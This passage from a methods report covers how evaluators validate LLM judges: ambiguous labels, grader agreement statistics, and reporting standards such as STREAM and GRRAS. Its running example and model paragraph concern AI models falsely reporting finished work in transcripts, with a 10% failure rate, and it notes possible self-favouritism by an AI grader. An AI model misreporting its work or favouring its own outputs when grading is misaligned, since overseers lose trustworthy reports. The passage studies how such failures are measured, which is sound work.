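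This can mislead an evaluator. Suppose 100 transcripts contain 10 clear failures, 70 clear non-failures and 20 that support either label. Human raters who have to choose mark those 20 as "no failure". Judge A also recognises that the 20 support either label, but marks them "failure" when it has to choose, so it matches the human raters on 80 transcripts. Judge B marks 6 of the clear failures as "failure" and everything else as "no failure", so it matches them on 96.

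Judge B looks better unless the evaluator wants every possible failure flagged. In that case, 30 should be flagged, and Judge A flags them all while Judge B misses 24.

Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh by agreement with people's single labels. When the comparison allowed for both labels, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

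The 30% figure depends on a simulation, because the datasets contained only a single label from each person. The researchers assumed various rates at which people who chose one label would also have accepted the other. For models, they asked for both a single label and every reasonable label, and observed directly that models differ in how they handle open cases. On one task about fluent writing, the estimated chance that a model that chose the negative label would also accept the positive one ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across models.

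They prefer to give raters a "maybe" option with a definition, such as "choose this whenever both yes and no are reasonable". Where that isn't possible, raters can select every label they consider reasonable. For evaluators who already have single labels, collecting both a single label and all reasonable labels for about 100 outputs recovered most of the benefit in their tests.

Thomas and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about education. One expert may see a tutor's hint as good support, and another as giving away the answer. They argue that forcing a consensus removes a real difference of interpretation from the data, and suggest allowing several labels per item and recording the rater's confidence. Their paper is an argument with examples, so it doesn't show that these labels lead to better teaching tools. The argument is also weaker for behaviours that raters can check against a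 log. In the running example, only two of the ten disagreements remained open after review.

Safety decisions often need one label, because a developer has to release a model or hold it back, and a filter has to block a message or let it through. Guerdan and colleagues say that whoever uses the judge should decide how to resolve cases with more than one reading. A content moderator, for example, might treat every message that could be toxic as toxic. Raters can therefore still record both readings, and the evaluator can convert them into one label afterwards with a published rule.

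Evaluators have to decide how to count open transcripts before they calculate the failure rate. With the third person's labels, the failure rate in the running example is 7.5% if the two open transcripts count as non-failures and 8.5% if they count as failures. If the release limit were 8%, an evaluator who chose the rule after seeing the results could determine whether the model was released.

### What reporting standards ask for

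McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for model reports, the documents that developers publish about a new model's capabilities and risks. It covers benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge, though most of its grading requirements would suit any behavioural evaluation. Each criterion has a minimum and a higher requirement for full credit:

| Topic | Minimum | Full credit |
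|---|---|---|
| Human grading process | Describe the instructions and state whether grading was blinded | Also give the number of graders per item and explain how they settled disagreements |
| Agreement between human graders | State whether agreement was high | Give a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, or explain why none is suitable and describe the disagreements |
| Check of an automated grader | State whether the comparison was with human experts, another automated grader or nothing | Give an agreement statistic and say whether it covers all the outputs or a subset; if there was no check, explain why |

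STREAM assesses how complete a report is, so a developer can earn full credit for reporting a kappa of 0.1. It also accepts a Spearman correlation alone, which can hide a large difference in scores. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) shows why a report needs correlation, bias and mean absolute error. It gives all three for seven LLM graders, measured against teaching assistants' marks out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest correlation, 0.74, but its marks were on average 41 points lower than the teaching assistants'. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a correlation of 0.69 and a mean absolute error of 14 points.

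*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a benchmark about laboratory protocols, gives a good short example of checking one automated grader against another. Claude Opus 5 regraded 20 tasks with the same instructions as the original grader. The two gave identical grades 81.2% of the time, and the average score rose by 0.057 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.038 to 0.078). The paper also reports the change for each evaluated model, and Claude Opus 5's own score rose the most, by 0.106. That could be favouritism, but Claude Opus 5 also had the highest score under the original grader, and the other high scorers tended to gain more than the low scorers.

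*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report partly or fully met 16 of 23 criteria, but the best-documented evaluation in each report met fewer. It at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Claude and 5 of 19 for Gemini. These reports are now old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

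In their own study, two analysts independently scored most of the evaluations, then all three authors discussed the disagreements and voted on the few that remained. The main text describes this process but doesn't report how often the analysts agreed before the discussion. Their agreement on the new reports would have been a useful test of STREAM's wording, which McCaslin and colleagues had revised after five people tried it on two earlier reports.

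Medical researchers have had a more general checklist since 2011, the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS). Researchers who follow it describe the raters and the material, explain how they chose the sample, and state whether the raters worked independently. They also report the statistical uncertainty of their reliability estimates, which STREAM's criteria on grader agreement do not include.

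### A model paragraph

A report on the running example could include the following text. The severity figures and the details about the raters and the review are invented.

> An LLM judge marked 123 of 1,200 transcripts (10%) as false reports of finished work. To check its scores, a software engineer scored a random sample of 200 transcripts using the written rubric and the full tool logs, without seeing the judge's scores, the evaluated model's name or the expected failure rate. Both marked 12 transcripts as failures and 178 as non-failures, while the judge alone marked 6 as failures and the engineer alone marked 4. Cohen's kappa was 0.68 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.87), positive agreement was 0.71 and negative agreement was 0.97. On the severity scale from 0 to 10, the mean absolute difference was 0.36 points, and giving every transcript a 0 would have differed from the engineer's scores by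 0.55. Among the 30 transcripts that at least one scorer rated above 0, the mean absolute difference was 2.4. The judge's scores were 0.15 points higher on average (95% interval −0.02 to 0.32). These figures use the scores from before any discussion. A third person then reviewed the ten disagreements and found 3 failures, 5 non-failures and 2 transcripts that support either label. The 10% failure rate uses the judge's labels throughout. With the engineer's labels as the reference, the corrected rate is 8.8% (95% interval 5.9% to 11.8%). After the review, we added a rule about claims that the model later corrects, but we have not yet tested it on new transcripts.
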